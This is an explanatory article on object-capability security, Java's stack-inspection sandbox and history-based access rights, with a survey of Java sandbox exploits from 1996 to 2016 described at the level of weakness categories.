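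Boebert's conclusion does hold where a capability is just a string of bits, as in the operating system Amoeba, because a program can then send a capability wherever it can send data. E's references between machines also depend on secret numbers, and Miller and Shapiro say these references give somewhat weaker protection than references within one machine. They also quote Boebert's later description of his 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

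In 2015 Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that the paper by Miller and colleagues "cheats a bit" by meeting objections with extensions to the model. The complaint doesn't fit the caretaker, which is an ordinary program that Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design could already support. It is more justified for the answer to Boebert, which needs separate access modes for data and capabilities. Boebert had defined a capability as a reference with an access mode such as read or write, and Miller and colleagues maintain that the result still fits his definition.

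### What the replies do not solve

Revoking a capability does not take back data already read through it. In the caretaker example, the checker read the letter at step 3, and step 5 did not affect the text it had already copied. If the checker can send messages to another program, it can pass on that text even after the editor has revoked its access.

Covert channels also remain. When Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in 1973, he asked how to stop a service from leaking its customer's data by any means. Miller and Shapiro claim to solve the problem only for communication through the system's official operations. Even with the data diode in place, the high program could signal a one by keeping the processor busy and a zero by leaving it idle. The low program could read the message by timing its own work.

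Auditing access is harder with capabilities than with access control lists. Wrappers can hide who can read the letter, and caretakers add to this problem. The checker's references look the same whether or not the editor has revoked access, so an investigator has to examine the caretaker's code and current state. A programmer can make a caretaker record calls, but only those that go through it.

### Formal proofs

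The arguments so far depend on a language following the model's rules. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly set out to prove what follows when a language obeys those rules. They modelled a web page as components from different suppliers that run one after another in shared memory.

For a component *t* and memory *H*, they write auth(*H*, *t*) for an upper limit on what *t* can read and write. Suppose *t* runs and changes the memory from *H* to *K* while another component, *u*, waits its turn. If *t* writes to nothing that *u* has authority to read, then *u*'s authority must stay the same. Otherwise it may grow, but only within this limit:

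auth(*K*, *u*) ⊆ auth(*H*, *u*) ∪ auth(*H*, *t*) ∪ *N*

*N* stands for access to memory that *t* has just created, so *u* can gain only what *t* already had or has just made. Maffeis and colleagues call a language with these two properties authority safe. They proved that every capability-safe language, as they define it, is authority safe, and that components in such a language stay isolated if their starting authorities do not allow one to influence another.

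They then proved capability safety for the core of Cajita, the restricted JavaScript behind Google's Caja project. Cajita had no formal specification, so they inferred the core language from the implementation and left out some features. Their result therefore applies to Cajita's design, not to the code Google shipped. It also assumes a deterministic language in which no component interrupts another. A second JavaScript subset was authority safe without following the object-capability model, so isolation alone does not require object capabilities.

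Isolation covers the spell-checker and the game, which share nothing, but not the spell-checker and the letter, because the read-only wrapper connects them. *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) proves a theorem that accounts for how such wrappers behave. The theorem applies to a simplified JavaScript without exceptions or prototypes (which JavaScript objects use to inherit from one another).

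One of their smaller examples, in an even simpler language, has an object `out` that prints text and a wrapper that prints only capitals:

```
upp = text => out.print(toUpperCase(text))
```

They proved that code with access to `upp` but not to `out` can print only capitals, however the code is written. Their theorem generalises this. If every value the code receives obeys a chosen rule about effects, such as "prints only capitals", then so does everything the code does with those values.

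Capabilities can enforce the rule only if it allows code to do nothing, to perform one permitted action after another, and to create new objects in memory, so the theorem cannot limit memory use. The theorem also depends on the absence of ambient authority, since code that could name `out` directly would not need `upp`. Devriese and colleagues apply the theorem to a web page that gives an advertisement a wrapper for its own part of the page. If the advertisement starts with no other capability and its code finishes running, the rest of the page is unchanged.

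They did not deal with patterns as complex as the membrane. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) does, for a small language with functions, mutable memory and concurrent threads. Its proofs rely on "low" values, from which no code can extract a direct reference to private state. A programmer writes assertions about a program's private state, for example that a certain variable always equals 2. If the programmer proves that the program gives untrusted code only low values, the untrusted code cannot make an assertion fail. The untrusted code must contain no assertions of its own, since it could assert something false.

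Swasey and colleagues proved that a read-only wrapper is safe to share, provided that whatever it reads is also low. A letter that returned its real paragraph objects would fail that condition if those objects exposed private state. They also verified sealed boxes, the caretaker and the membrane, and checked every proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The proofs assume that the runtime implements the language correctly, so a bug that let code forge a reference would invalidate the guarantee.

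Proofs of this kind take expert work for each program. *Capabilities* (2018) presents a method that takes less work, for a small formal language. The method limits the effects of a piece of code according to the capabilities the code can access. It needs only ordinary type-checking, with no separate analysis of effects.

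## How did Java's sandbox decide what code could do?

Java follows part of the object-capability model. Code cannot forge a reference, and the language hides an object's private fields. But any class can write `new FileInputStream("bank.txt")`, so the power to open files is ambient. Sun Microsystems, which created Java, kept such calls but made the library code that carries them out check which code was calling before allowing or refusing the request.

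### From applets to policy files

Java's first development kit, JDK 1.0, let code from the local disk do anything. An applet from the network could not use the file system and could connect only to the machine it came from. In *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (1997), Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues point out that these rules protected users' files but also ruled out useful programs, such as a replacement for the user's word processor.

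The runtime distinguished the two cases by checking the call stack, the list of method calls that have started but not finished. Each entry, or frame, recorded the class whose code was running, and each class recorded the class loader that had loaded it. If any frame belonged to a class from outside the local system, the runtime applied the applet rules.

This was too crude for HotJava, a browser written in Java. Sometimes an applet called the file code directly, and sometimes a system function called it to do something safe for the applet. The applet was on the stack in both cases, so its presence there didn't distinguish them. Sun worked around this by hard-coding how many stack frames should separate the system code from the applet.

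JDK 1.1 introduced signed applets. If the user's machine recognized the signer's key, the applet got the same trust as local code. Otherwise, it stayed in the sandbox. *An Introduction to Java 2 Security*, in *Securing Java*, calls this "a black-and-white trust model". For example, a spell-checker signed with a recognized key could read every file the user could.

Li Gong joined Sun in 1996 and led a redesign that came out in 1998 as JDK 1.2, according to *Java Security Architecture Revisited*. Users and administrators could now give each body of code its own permissions by editing a text file. Gong, Mueller and colleagues, in *Going Beyond the Sandbox*, call this fine-grained access control. An entry for the spell-checker might look like this:

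```
grant codeBase "file:/editor/plugins/speller.jar" {
  permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ana/letter.txt", "read";
  permission java.io.FilePermission "/editor/words.dic", "read";
};
```

The `codeBase` line gives the code's location, and an entry can also require a signature. Code that matches several entries gets the permissions in all of them.

Java could now apply the same rules to local programs as to applets. But according to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, an ordinary application faced these checks only if it installed a Security Manager itself or the user turned one on when starting it.

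### The parts and their jobs

The permission check relied on several other parts of the runtime:

| Part | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| Bytecode verifier | Check compiled Java code before it ran and reject code that broke the language's rules, for example by treating a number as a reference |
| Class loader | Find the code for each class name, record where it came from, and keep one applet's classes separate from another's |
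| Protection domain | Group classes that had the same origin and the same permissions |
| Restricted packages | Keep ordinary code away from internal parts of Java's library unless it had a specific permission |
| Security Manager | Allow or refuse each sensitive operation |

A failure in one part could undermine the others. For example, if a class loader recorded the wrong origin for a piece of code, the policy would grant that code the wrong permissions.

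The library code also had to call the Security Manager before every dangerous operation. Wallach and colleagues say the check added only one line to each protected class, but any class that lacked it could let an attacker in.

### Walking the stack

By default, the Security Manager passed each request to a class called AccessController, which examined the call stack. This method is called stack inspection. In simplified form:

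```
function checkPermission(p) {
  for frame in callStack, newest to oldest {
    if (not frame.domain.has(p)) throw "access denied"
    if (frame.isPrivileged) return
  }
  if (not inheritedPermissions.has(p)) throw "access denied"
}
```

Normally, every caller on the stack must hold the permission. A method can change this by calling `doPrivileged`, which marks the method's frame as privileged while a chosen piece of code runs. When the stack walk reaches a privileged frame whose domain has the permission, Java allows the request without examining older frames.

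Any code may call `doPrivileged`, but a plug-in cannot gain a permission by marking its own frame, because the walk checks each frame's permissions before it looks for the mark.

The last line deals with threads, which are separate sequences of calls within one program. A new thread begins with an empty stack, so a plug-in could otherwise escape the limits of its own frame by starting one. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) explains that when a program creates a thread, the runtime works out which permissions are in effect and applies them as the oldest frame of the new stack.

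The rule can also be written with sets. Number the frames from 1 (oldest) to *n* (newest), and let *S*ᵢ be the permissions of frame *i*'s domain. If no frame is privileged, the permissions in effect are

*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

If frame *k* is the newest privileged frame, they are

*S*ₖ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Java's designers chose to compute the set of permissions in effect only when a check occurred, rather than update it every time a call entered or left a protection domain. Oracle explains that programs cross between domains far more often than they request a protected resource, so most of those updates would have been unnecessary.

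Netscape and Microsoft had already built similar systems into version 4.0 of their browsers. Wallach and colleagues describe two problems with the simplest version of such a design, in which trusted code turns a privilege on, opens a file and turns the privilege off again. Another thread running in between could use the privilege too. The programmer might also forget to turn it off, especially if an error interrupts the method. Attaching the privilege to a stack frame solves both problems, since each thread has its own stack and the frame disappears when the method ends.

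In a luring attack, trusted code with a privilege turned on is tricked into calling untrusted code. This can happen because libraries often call back into a program, for instance to tell an applet to redraw its window. Checking the stack from the newest frame prevents the attack, because the check reaches the untrusted frame before the privileged one and refuses the request.

### Three requests from the spell-checker

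Suppose the policy gives the editor access to all the user's files, gives Java's own library every permission, and lets the plug-in read only letter.txt and words.dic. The plug-in tries to open bank.txt. The diagram leaves out the stack frames of the checking code.

```
newest   FileInputStream     has permission        continue
         Checker.check       lacks permission      REFUSE
oldest   Editor.main         has permission        not examined
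```

The plug-in does not gain the editor's wider access. The same rule stops it from opening forbidden files through a library method that opens any file its caller names without its own check, because the plug-in's frame is still on the stack when Java checks permissions.

Some requests should succeed even though the plug-in lacks the permission. To display a misspelt word, it calls a trusted library that must read a font file. Oracle gives almost the same example to explain why `doPrivileged` exists. The library's method could be:

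```
function loadSerifFont() {
  return doPrivileged(() => openFile("/fonts/serif.ttf").readAll())
}
```

The walk now ends before it reaches the plug-in:

```
newest   FileInputStream            has permission               continue
         FontLibrary (privileged)   has permission               ALLOW
         Checker.check              lacks permission             not examined
oldest   Editor.main                has permission               not examined
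```

The plug-in has authority to get the contents of one font file through the library, but no permission to open the file itself. Now suppose that the library's programmer wants to support any font and writes this instead:

```
function loadFont(fileName) {
  return doPrivileged(() => openFile(fileName).readAll())
}
```

If the plug-in passes in the name of the bank file, the stack looks exactly as it did for the font:

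```
newest   FileInputStream            has permission               continue
         FontLibrary (privileged)   has permission               ALLOW
         Checker.check              lacks permission             not examined
oldest   Editor.main                has permission               not examined
```

The library returns the bank details. It has become a confused deputy because it used its own authority to open a file the plug-in chose. O'Reilly's *Privileged Code* warns that privileged system code can read any file, regardless of its callers' permissions. The library should have opened only files from its own font folder, or left out `doPrivileged` when the caller chose the file.

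With this mechanism, if the user's code had been on the stack, Hardy's compiler would have failed when it made an ordinary request to write debugging output to the billing records. It would have needed `doPrivileged` only to write its statistics. This resembles Tymshare's "switch hats" call, but the default is safer because code that doesn't call `doPrivileged` gets only the permissions that all its callers share.

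Safety therefore depends on the privileged blocks, and a library's reviewers must find out which outside values can reach them. In *From Stack Inspection to Access Control*, Besson, Blanc and colleagues (2004) describe a tool they built to map the calls within a library, taking account of the permissions of unknown and possibly hostile callers. Reviewers can search the map for likely defects.

### Three designs compared in 1997

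Java's designers had alternatives to using the stack. Wallach and colleagues compared stack inspection with capabilities and with name-space management, a method they had built themselves.

All three designs run trusted and untrusted code in one process, and Wallach and colleagues estimated how much time that saved. A call between two software components took 0.2 microseconds in the same process and 230 microseconds across processes. Java programs crossed between more and less trusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time. Putting a process boundary at each crossing would have slowed them by a factor of seven to nine. The estimate is rough because it combines measurements from different machines and because programmers who had to use separate processes would have designed their programs to make fewer crossings.

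Name-space management controls which class a program gets when it uses a name. A modified class loader can hide the file class from the spell-checker, or substitute one that opens files only in a certain folder. Wallach and colleagues implemented this for Internet Explorer 3.0 in 4,500 lines of Java, without changing the virtual machine.

They judged the three designs mainly by Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, to which they added practical matters such as speed and compatibility:

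| | Capabilities | Stack inspection | Name-space management |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to change | The interfaces of Java's library | The virtual machine, plus a check in each protected class | The class loader, plus substitute classes |
| Do existing applets still run? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can code pass its access on? | Yes, to any code it can reach | Only during a call, and only to code that also has the permission | Sometimes, through general-purpose classes |
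| Can a program give one method less access? | Yes, by passing it fewer objects | Yes, by limiting when a privilege is on | No, access is fixed when the program links |
| Cost of a check | None, apart from any wrappers | A walk through the stack | None, apart from any wrappers |
| Does it extend to calls between machines? | Yes, naturally | Possibly, to show whom a request is for | Partly, like a directory service |

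Capabilities did best at giving each method only the access it needed. But Wallach and colleagues objected that programs could share capabilities freely, and they also found a compatibility problem. Existing Java code opened files by calling public constructors such as `new FileInputStream(name)`. A capability design would have had to hide those constructors and give each program a file-system object instead, which would have broken every program that called the constructors.

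Stack inspection added a check behind the constructors without changing the constructors themselves. The check could use the class that virtual machines already recorded in each stack frame. Applets that followed the old sandbox rules ran unmodified, and older system code could run with fewer permissions without a rewrite.

Name-space management was equally compatible, but newer Java features could undermine it, including reflection, which lets a program look up classes and call their methods while it runs. Another problem was that files and network connections shared the general class `InputStream`. Hiding that class would have broken networking, but leaving it visible let one program give another an open file.

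Even with stack inspection, Java treated open files much like capabilities. It checked permission only when a program opened a file, and any code that held the resulting stream could then read from it. An editor could therefore have given its spell-checker a stream for the letter being checked without giving it permission to open files.

Wallach and colleagues recommended combining the three designs rather than choosing one, and called the complexity of stack inspection "troubling". They judged security by analysing the designs, without testing them against attackers. Wallach had been a visiting member of the Netscape team that designed one of the stack-based systems.

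### What the stack leaves out

The stack contains only calls that have not yet finished. Suppose the editor lets its spell-checker choose a dictionary:

```
name = checker.chooseDictionary()    // returns "bank.txt"
text = openFile(name).readAll()
checker.setWords(text)
```

By the time the editor opens the file, `chooseDictionary` has returned, so only the editor and Java's library are on the stack. Both may read bank.txt. The editor then gives the text to the plug-in, even though no code has called `doPrivileged` and every check has worked as designed.

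Stack inspection controls what untrusted code does while it is running, but not how its results affect trusted code later. Fournet and Gordon illustrate this with a function they call `foolishDisplayFile`, which displays whatever file an untrusted function has chosen.

Checking the file name would fix this example, but sometimes the name is hidden. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, imagine a trusted library class, `Task`, that stores a file name and deletes the file when someone calls its `start` method. The plug-in creates a `Task` for an important file and returns it to the editor. When the editor calls `start`, there is no untrusted frame on the stack. The editor cannot inspect the file name because it is private to the object, and may not know that this kind of task deletes files.

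Errors can have the same effect. A plug-in can change the name that trusted code has stored for a temporary file, then deliberately cause an error. The trusted error handler then deletes the file with the new name instead of the temporary file, after the plug-in's frame has left the stack.

Fournet and Gordon proved two guarantees of stack inspection for a small formal language. The first is that untrusted code with permissions *S*, running by itself, cannot perform an operation that needs a permission outside *S*. The second is that untrusted code cannot cause such an operation in a larger program if the trusted code discards the untrusted code's results. This second guarantee does not cover an editor that uses its spell-checker's answers. Both proofs assume that no code in the program uses the equivalent of `doPrivileged` for permissions outside *S*.

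They also found that stack inspection interferes with ordinary compiler optimizations. When a method's last action is to call another method, tail-call elimination saves memory by discarding the first method's frame before the call. If the plug-in's last action were to call a library method that displays a file, its frame would be gone before the check, and a forbidden request would succeed. Most systems with stack inspection therefore prohibit or restrict this optimization.

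### Rights that depend on history

Abadi and Fournet proposed basing permissions on all the code that has run, including code that has already returned. They designed the method mainly for the Common Language Runtime, Microsoft's equivalent of the Java virtual machine. Each thread keeps a variable containing its current rights, and the runtime updates it whenever a piece of code runs:

```
currentRights = currentRights ∩ rightsOf(code)
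```

Returning from a call does not restore the lost rights. In the dictionary example, the two methods differ only after the plug-in has finished:

| Step | Rights with stack inspection | Rights based on history |
|---|---|---|
| The editor starts | All the user's files | All the user's files |
| The plug-in chooses a dictionary | letter.txt and words.dic | letter.txt and words.dic |
| The editor opens the chosen file | All the user's files | letter.txt and words.dic |

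The editor now fails to open bank.txt. It would also fail to save the letter, so it needs a way to get its rights back. Abadi and Fournet suggest a construct called Accept:

```
accept {
  name = checker.chooseDictionary()
  if (not knownDictionaries.contains(name)) throw "unknown dictionary"
}
text = openFile(name).readAll()
```

The editor regains its earlier rights if the block finishes normally, but they stay reduced if the block ends with an error. A second construct, Grant, works much like `doPrivileged`. Programmers who know nothing about security get the cautious behaviour by default, and reviewers can concentrate on the places where code restores its rights.

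However, Accept does not check anything. Abadi and Fournet note that putting an Accept around every call to less trusted code reproduces stack inspection. A programmer who adds Accepts just to stop error messages would bring back the original weakness.

History-based rights are never greater than those under stack inspection if both methods start with the same permissions and no call can return with more rights than it started with. An older program that switched to the history-based method should therefore be at least as secure, but it might fail more often. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann also say that the method is safe but may stop authorized code from running. A thread loses rights after running a plug-in even if it ignores the plug-in's result, because the method records which code ran, not which data the program used.

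Information can also travel between threads. If the plug-in puts a file name in shared memory, a thread that has never run the plug-in can read the name and still have all its rights. Abadi and Fournet advise caution with shared memory and suggest keeping one set of rights for a group of threads or a whole process, which would reduce the rights of more code. The rights variable can also leak information, because later code that is refused access can learn that less trusted code has run.

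Abadi and Fournet wrote parts of the system and studied its performance and its compatibility with existing libraries. They had not built it into the Common Language Runtime, so they had no detailed measurements of its speed.

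## Why was Java's sandbox breached so often?

Attackers could usually get past stack inspection more easily by finding library code that skipped the check, or by breaking a guarantee the check relied on, so few needed the gaps that Abadi and Fournet studied. Researchers found both kinds of flaw within a year of Java's release.

### What the Princeton team found in 1996

Sun released Java in mid-1995 with its HotJava browser, and Netscape soon licensed it for Navigator, then the leading browser. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, examined both browsers and Java's first development kit. The flaws they describe had several causes:

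| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A missing check | HotJava let applets read the user's environment variables, which can reveal what software is installed |
| A check that relied on the attacker's information | Applets could connect only to the machine they came from, but the check used network addresses that an attacker's server could falsify |
| Exposed internal data | HotJava kept its proxy settings in public variables, so an applet could send the user's web traffic through an attacker's machine |
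| Memory errors | Some code written in C copied text without checking that it would fit |
| Weak separation between applets | One applet could stop or slow down another |
| A rule that only the compiler enforced | An applet could create its own class loader |

The class loader flaw was the most serious. An applet with its own class loader could decide which class each name referred to. It could make two pieces of code treat the same object as different types, and then read or change private data throughout the system. Java's compiler rejected the source code needed to do this, but the bytecode verifier accepted the equivalent bytecode, which an attacker could write without the compiler. Dean and colleagues discovered the flaw just before their paper was due and had no time to explore all the consequences.

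They also judged the Security Manager as a reference monitor, a component that controls every access to protected resources. A reference monitor should run every time, resist tampering and be verifiable. The Security Manager failed on all three counts. Library programmers had to remember to call it, and if they forgot, the operation went ahead. An applet could use the class loader flaw to change the Security Manager's own variables. Nobody could verify it, because Java had no precise definition of what its programs meant.

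Sun also had not identified Java's trusted computing base. Security depended on code scattered across the runtime and, in HotJava's case, on a large browser. Dean and colleagues thought that working out which parts needed to be trustworthy would have revealed the problems they exploited.

Sun and Netscape patched many of the flaws, but Dean and colleagues expected more to appear because of how the systems were built. They concluded that Java in its existing form "cannot easily be made secure", and suspected that competing systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny. *Java Security: Web Browsers and Beyond* (1997) extended the findings to Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

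### The browser attacks of 2012 and 2013

By 2012, criminals were exploiting Java flaws on a large scale. In April, Krebs on Security (2012) reported that a trojan called Flashback had used one to infect Macs, and included a map of 550,000 infected machines. The same flaw was already in exploit kits for Windows, packages of ready-made attacks that criminals install on websites. Oracle, which had bought Sun in 2010, had fixed the flaw in February, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and released the fix only in April, according to Fortune's *Apple closes a trojan loophole after 550,000 Macs are infected* (2012). By then the count of infected Macs had reached 600,000.

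On 30 August 2012, Oracle issued an emergency alert about three flaws with the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Attackers were already using one of them, and a user only had to visit a malicious web page. Attackers could exploit the flaws only through untrusted applets and similar programs started from the web, so servers and ordinary desktop programs were not affected. According to *CVE-2012-4681* (2012), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, the attack used a "trusted immediate caller" to reach restricted classes and then private data.

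Another flaw let an applet grant itself permission to run any code, according to CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, an alert that the US government's computer emergency team first issued on 10 January 2013. *Java software said to put computers in peril* (2013) reported that the team was "currently unaware of a practical solution to this problem" and advised people to disable Java.

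Oracle released a fix three days later and also changed the default settings so that Java always asked the user before running an unsigned applet. The government team still recommended temporarily turning Java off in browsers because of the number and severity of this and earlier flaws, according to CISA's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013).

Oracle (2013) released its next set of patches before the scheduled date of 19 February because attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws. CRN's *Oracle Issues Massive Java Update Early* reported fixes for 50 vulnerabilities, 49 of them remotely exploitable. Soon afterwards, Oracle had to issue another emergency alert for a flaw that attackers were exploiting. This flaw was present in versions newer than those the February patches had replaced.

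Technology companies were among the victims. The Next Web (2013) reported on 15 February that Facebook had found malware on several employees' laptops. Facebook said the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw to bypass the Java sandbox. Four days later Apple said that a small number of its computers had also been infected, through a website for software developers. It had no evidence that any data had left the company, according to DW's *Tech giant Apple hacked* (2013). Microsoft then disclosed a similar attack, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft suffers from same hacking attack as Apple, Facebook* (2013). Twitter had reset 250,000 passwords at the start of February and advised people to disable Java in their browsers. The security company F-Secure suspected, but did not establish, that the attackers had got into Twitter through Java.

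Kaspersky's *Java under attack* reports that the antivirus company detected 14.1 million attacks using Java exploits between September 2012 and August 2013, a third more than in the previous twelve months. The number of reported vulnerabilities rose from 51 to 161, though most posed no great threat. Many users were also slow to update. Six weeks after the latest version came out, only 42.5% of the Java users in Kaspersky's data had installed it.

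The attacks then declined. Cisco tracked 54 urgent new Java vulnerabilities in 2013 and 19 in 2014. Only one of the ten most commonly exploited vulnerabilities in 2014 involved Java. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, still calls Java the number one attack vector for both years.

Java's popularity helps explain why people looked for flaws in its sandbox, but they found so many because of the sandbox itself. Kaspersky attributes the large number of vulnerabilities partly to this popularity, which attracted both criminals and researchers. It also says that Java's developers could not have anticipated such attacks, a claim that is hard to accept because the sandbox existed to contain malicious code and the Princeton team had published its warnings in 1996.

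### Eighty-seven exploits

In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, to find out which parts of Java's design attackers relied on. They ran each one in an isolated environment. If an exploit was meant to disable the sandbox, they turned on the default Security Manager first and checked afterward whether it was still in place.

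They discarded exploits that did not work, cut the rest down to their essential code and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two were denial-of-service attacks. Three analysts reviewed how each exploit worked, settling disagreements through discussion, and the team identified nine common weaknesses:

| Weakness | Exploits | What goes wrong |
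|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of restricted classes | 32 | Untrusted code uses internal library classes that should be off limits |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | 31 | Untrusted code loads classes it should not be able to access |
| Unauthorized definition of privileged classes | 31 | A class written by the attacker receives every permission |
| Reflective access to methods and fields | 28 | Reflection gives untrusted code access to private parts of a class |
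| Confused deputies | 22 | A trusted class makes a call on behalf of untrusted code |
| Caller sensitivity | 22 | A method relaxes its rules because its direct caller is trusted |
| MethodHandles | 21 | A newer alternative to reflection exposes methods or private data |
| Serialization and type confusion | 9 | Java rebuilds a stored object in a state that should be impossible, or mistakes one type of object for another |
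| Privileged code execution | 7 | An attacker's request passes every permission check |

The counts add up to more than 61 because one exploit can use several weaknesses.

The exploits also fell into three kinds. Thirty-one were restricted-class attacks, which combined several steps to obtain and misuse an internal class. Another 28 were single-step attacks, which needed only one flaw. Holzinger and colleagues say these are hard to prevent systematically because the flaws were of various types and in different components. The last two were information-hiding attacks, which accessed private data and used it to disable the security checks.

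Security Explorations, a research company, supplied 52 of the 87 exploits, so the counts may reflect what its researchers chose to investigate. Another 22 came from Metasploit, a toolkit used in security testing. The paper describes the exploits as "found in the wild", which usually means that criminals have used them, but many were researchers' demonstrations. The official vulnerability numbers, for exploits that had them, dated from 2003 to 2013.

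The study also counts each exploit once, whether it infected hundreds of thousands of computers or was never used outside a laboratory. Kaspersky found that nearly half the attacks it detected used six groups of exploits. At least one major real attack, in August 2012, does fit the study's pattern because it combined restricted classes with a check on the immediate caller.

### Trusting the direct caller

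Stack inspection normally requires every relevant caller to have permission. Some of Java's library methods, known as caller-sensitive methods, instead checked only the class that called them directly.

One caller-sensitive method finds a class by name, using its direct caller's class loader. If Java's own library calls it, the method can find internal classes that are closed to a plug-in. Others give access to a class's private members and skip a permission check if their direct caller is trusted.

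Suppose the spell-checker plug-in wants an internal class. If it asks for the class itself, the method refuses. But it may be able to find a trusted library class that will make the call for it:

| Who makes the request? | Result if Java checks every caller | Result if Java checks only the direct caller |
|---|---|---|
| The plug-in | Refuse | Refuse |
| A trusted class, on behalf of the plug-in | Refuse | Allow |

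The trusted class has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. In the earlier font example, the library's programmer had called `doPrivileged`, so a reviewer could at least search for that call. Here the programmer requested no extra privilege and may not know the class has any. Caller-sensitive methods can thus make an ordinary helper that passes on other code's calls a security flaw.

A trusted helper class can look safe even to a careful reader. In nine exploits, the class appeared to call methods only on itself, but Java's reflection ignored that restriction for static methods, which belong to a class rather than an object. In four others, MethodHandles caused Java to misidentify the direct caller. Holzinger and colleagues cite these cases as evidence of how error-prone caller sensitivity is.

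*Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, a later paper by Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, traced the problem to shortcuts that Java's developers had taken for convenience and speed. These shortcuts made routine maintenance risky. Moving a call from one class to another could introduce a security flaw without otherwise changing the program's behavior, because the direct caller had changed.

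In their 2016 study, Holzinger and colleagues contrast this implicit privilege with code that raises its privileges explicitly. More than 20 exploits used confused deputies that had gained privilege implicitly, while four abused explicit elevation, all specific to IBM's version of Java. The researchers suggest that explicit elevation is easier to control, but say that this needs further study. Their comparison does not account for how often the library used each method, so there may have been more opportunities to make mistakes with implicit privilege.

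### Why the patches did not last

When Oracle fixed a confused deputy, it usually left the caller-sensitive methods unchanged. An attacker who found another trusted class with a similar flaw could reuse the rest of the exploit with it.

Holzinger and colleagues broke the 61 exploits into 37 building blocks. Ten were ordinary Java features, and 27 were actions that a security flaw made possible, such as loading a forbidden class. The exploits used only 33 different combinations of these blocks, because several did the same things through different flaws.

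Some official fixes were so narrow that the old attack still worked with small changes. An exploit for a 2013 release of Java 7 could be adapted to run on a Java 8 update available in 2016. The same was true of an exploit for IBM's version of Java. Holzinger and colleagues remark that even the vendors seemed to have lost track of what the sandbox's parts were for and how they should work together. Dozens of developers had worked on the code over more than a decade, and almost none of the original ones were still in charge.

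The growing list of restricted packages, which are closed to plug-ins, shows the same habit of treating problems one at a time:

| Java version | Restricted packages, not counting subpackages |
|---|---|
| First release of Java 7 | 4 |
| Java 7 update 11, the emergency release of January 2013 | 8 |
| Java 8 update 92, current in 2016 | 47 |

The study does not explain the increase, but a likely reason is that restricting a package is easier than rewriting it. Many internal classes did little or no checking because their developers expected only trusted code to use them. Adding the package to the list kept plug-ins out, but anyone who got around the list could still exploit the classes. Maintainers also had to remember to add every new package that needed protection.

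Of the 31 exploits that used restricted classes in several steps, 22 combined a confused deputy with a caller-sensitive method. Changing a few caller-sensitive methods would have stopped all 22. Java already had a version of the class-finding method that made the caller specify the class loader. Holzinger and colleagues recommended discouraging use of the caller-sensitive version rather than removing it immediately, which would have broken existing programs.

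### Would capabilities have stopped the attacks?

In an object-capability system, the spell-checker would gain nothing by sending a request through a more trusted class, unless that class used or gave away one of its own references. This suggests that capabilities would have prevented many of the exploits. Holzinger and colleagues did not test that idea, so the following classification is an inference from their descriptions:

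| Would the weakness remain in an object-capability system? | Weaknesses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Largely no | Caller sensitivity, privileged code execution, unauthorized definition of privileged classes | Rights do not depend on who is calling or where a class came from |
| In part | Confused deputies, loading of arbitrary classes, restricted classes, MethodHandles | Code cannot borrow another class's identity, but a trusted object can still misuse a reference or give it away |
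| Yes | Reflective access to private data, serialization and type confusion | The model depends on private state and unforgeable references |

The first group exists because Java attached permissions to classes. In an object-capability system, classes have no permissions of their own, so an attacker's class cannot gain any by appearing to belong to the library.

The last group would be at least as dangerous in a capability language as it was in Java, because a plug-in that can make the runtime treat one object as another may be able to obtain references that nobody gave it. Of the 28 exploits in the reflection row, 13 reached private data through confused deputies and caller-sensitive methods. A capability language could avoid those attacks by not offering that kind of reflection, but any remaining way to reach private data would break its rules.

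As a rough estimate from the published counts, 29 of the 61 exploits, or just under half, depended on identity-based privilege. Of these, 22 combined a confused deputy with a caller-sensitive method, and seven, in a separate category of attack, used privileged code execution. Most of the nine exploits that used serialization or type confusion would probably have had some counterpart in a capability system. The counts are not enough to classify the rest, because the weaknesses overlap.

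A capability design might also have limited the damage. Many of Java's full bypasses disabled the Security Manager, which removed every permission check at once. One private variable determined whether a Security Manager was present. An object-capability system has no equivalent switch, so a plug-in that tricked a font library would gain only the font library's own access. The design would not help if the attacker broke type safety or took control of a component with very broad access, such as the powerbox.

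Holzinger and colleagues described restricted classes as "capability-based", because code that obtained one could use it without further checks, and said that this design was very hard to implement securely. They preferred to put permission checks on the sensitive operations themselves.

Java's restricted classes were only partly like capabilities, though. Any code could request one by name, and Java granted or refused the request based on the caller. In Miller's model, code cannot obtain a powerful object just by knowing its name. The criticism is stronger when a trusted object leaks a reference. Plug-ins could always reach one internal class through a public variable without breaking any rule. Java's maintainers could have made the same mistake in a capability design, and a permission check inside the class might have caught it. The DarpaBrowser had many vulnerabilities even though it was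 built in E.

In 1996, Dean and colleagues proposed a trusted "Save" dialog that would give an applet access to the one file the user had chosen, much like a powerbox. But they considered Java's references less flexible than traditional capabilities, because a reference gave either full access to an object or none. A wrapper or facet can provide partial access, as with the read-only letter, but Java's library would have needed such objects throughout.

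Oracle could also have fixed much of the problem without adopting capabilities. Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues changed Java's library to remove most of the shortcuts, so code had to request extra privileges explicitly. Paderborn University, where some of the researchers worked, says this caused no loss of performance. Holzinger's doctoral thesis, *A systematic analysis and hardening of the Java security architecture* (2019), reports that the loss was small and that existing programs remained compatible.

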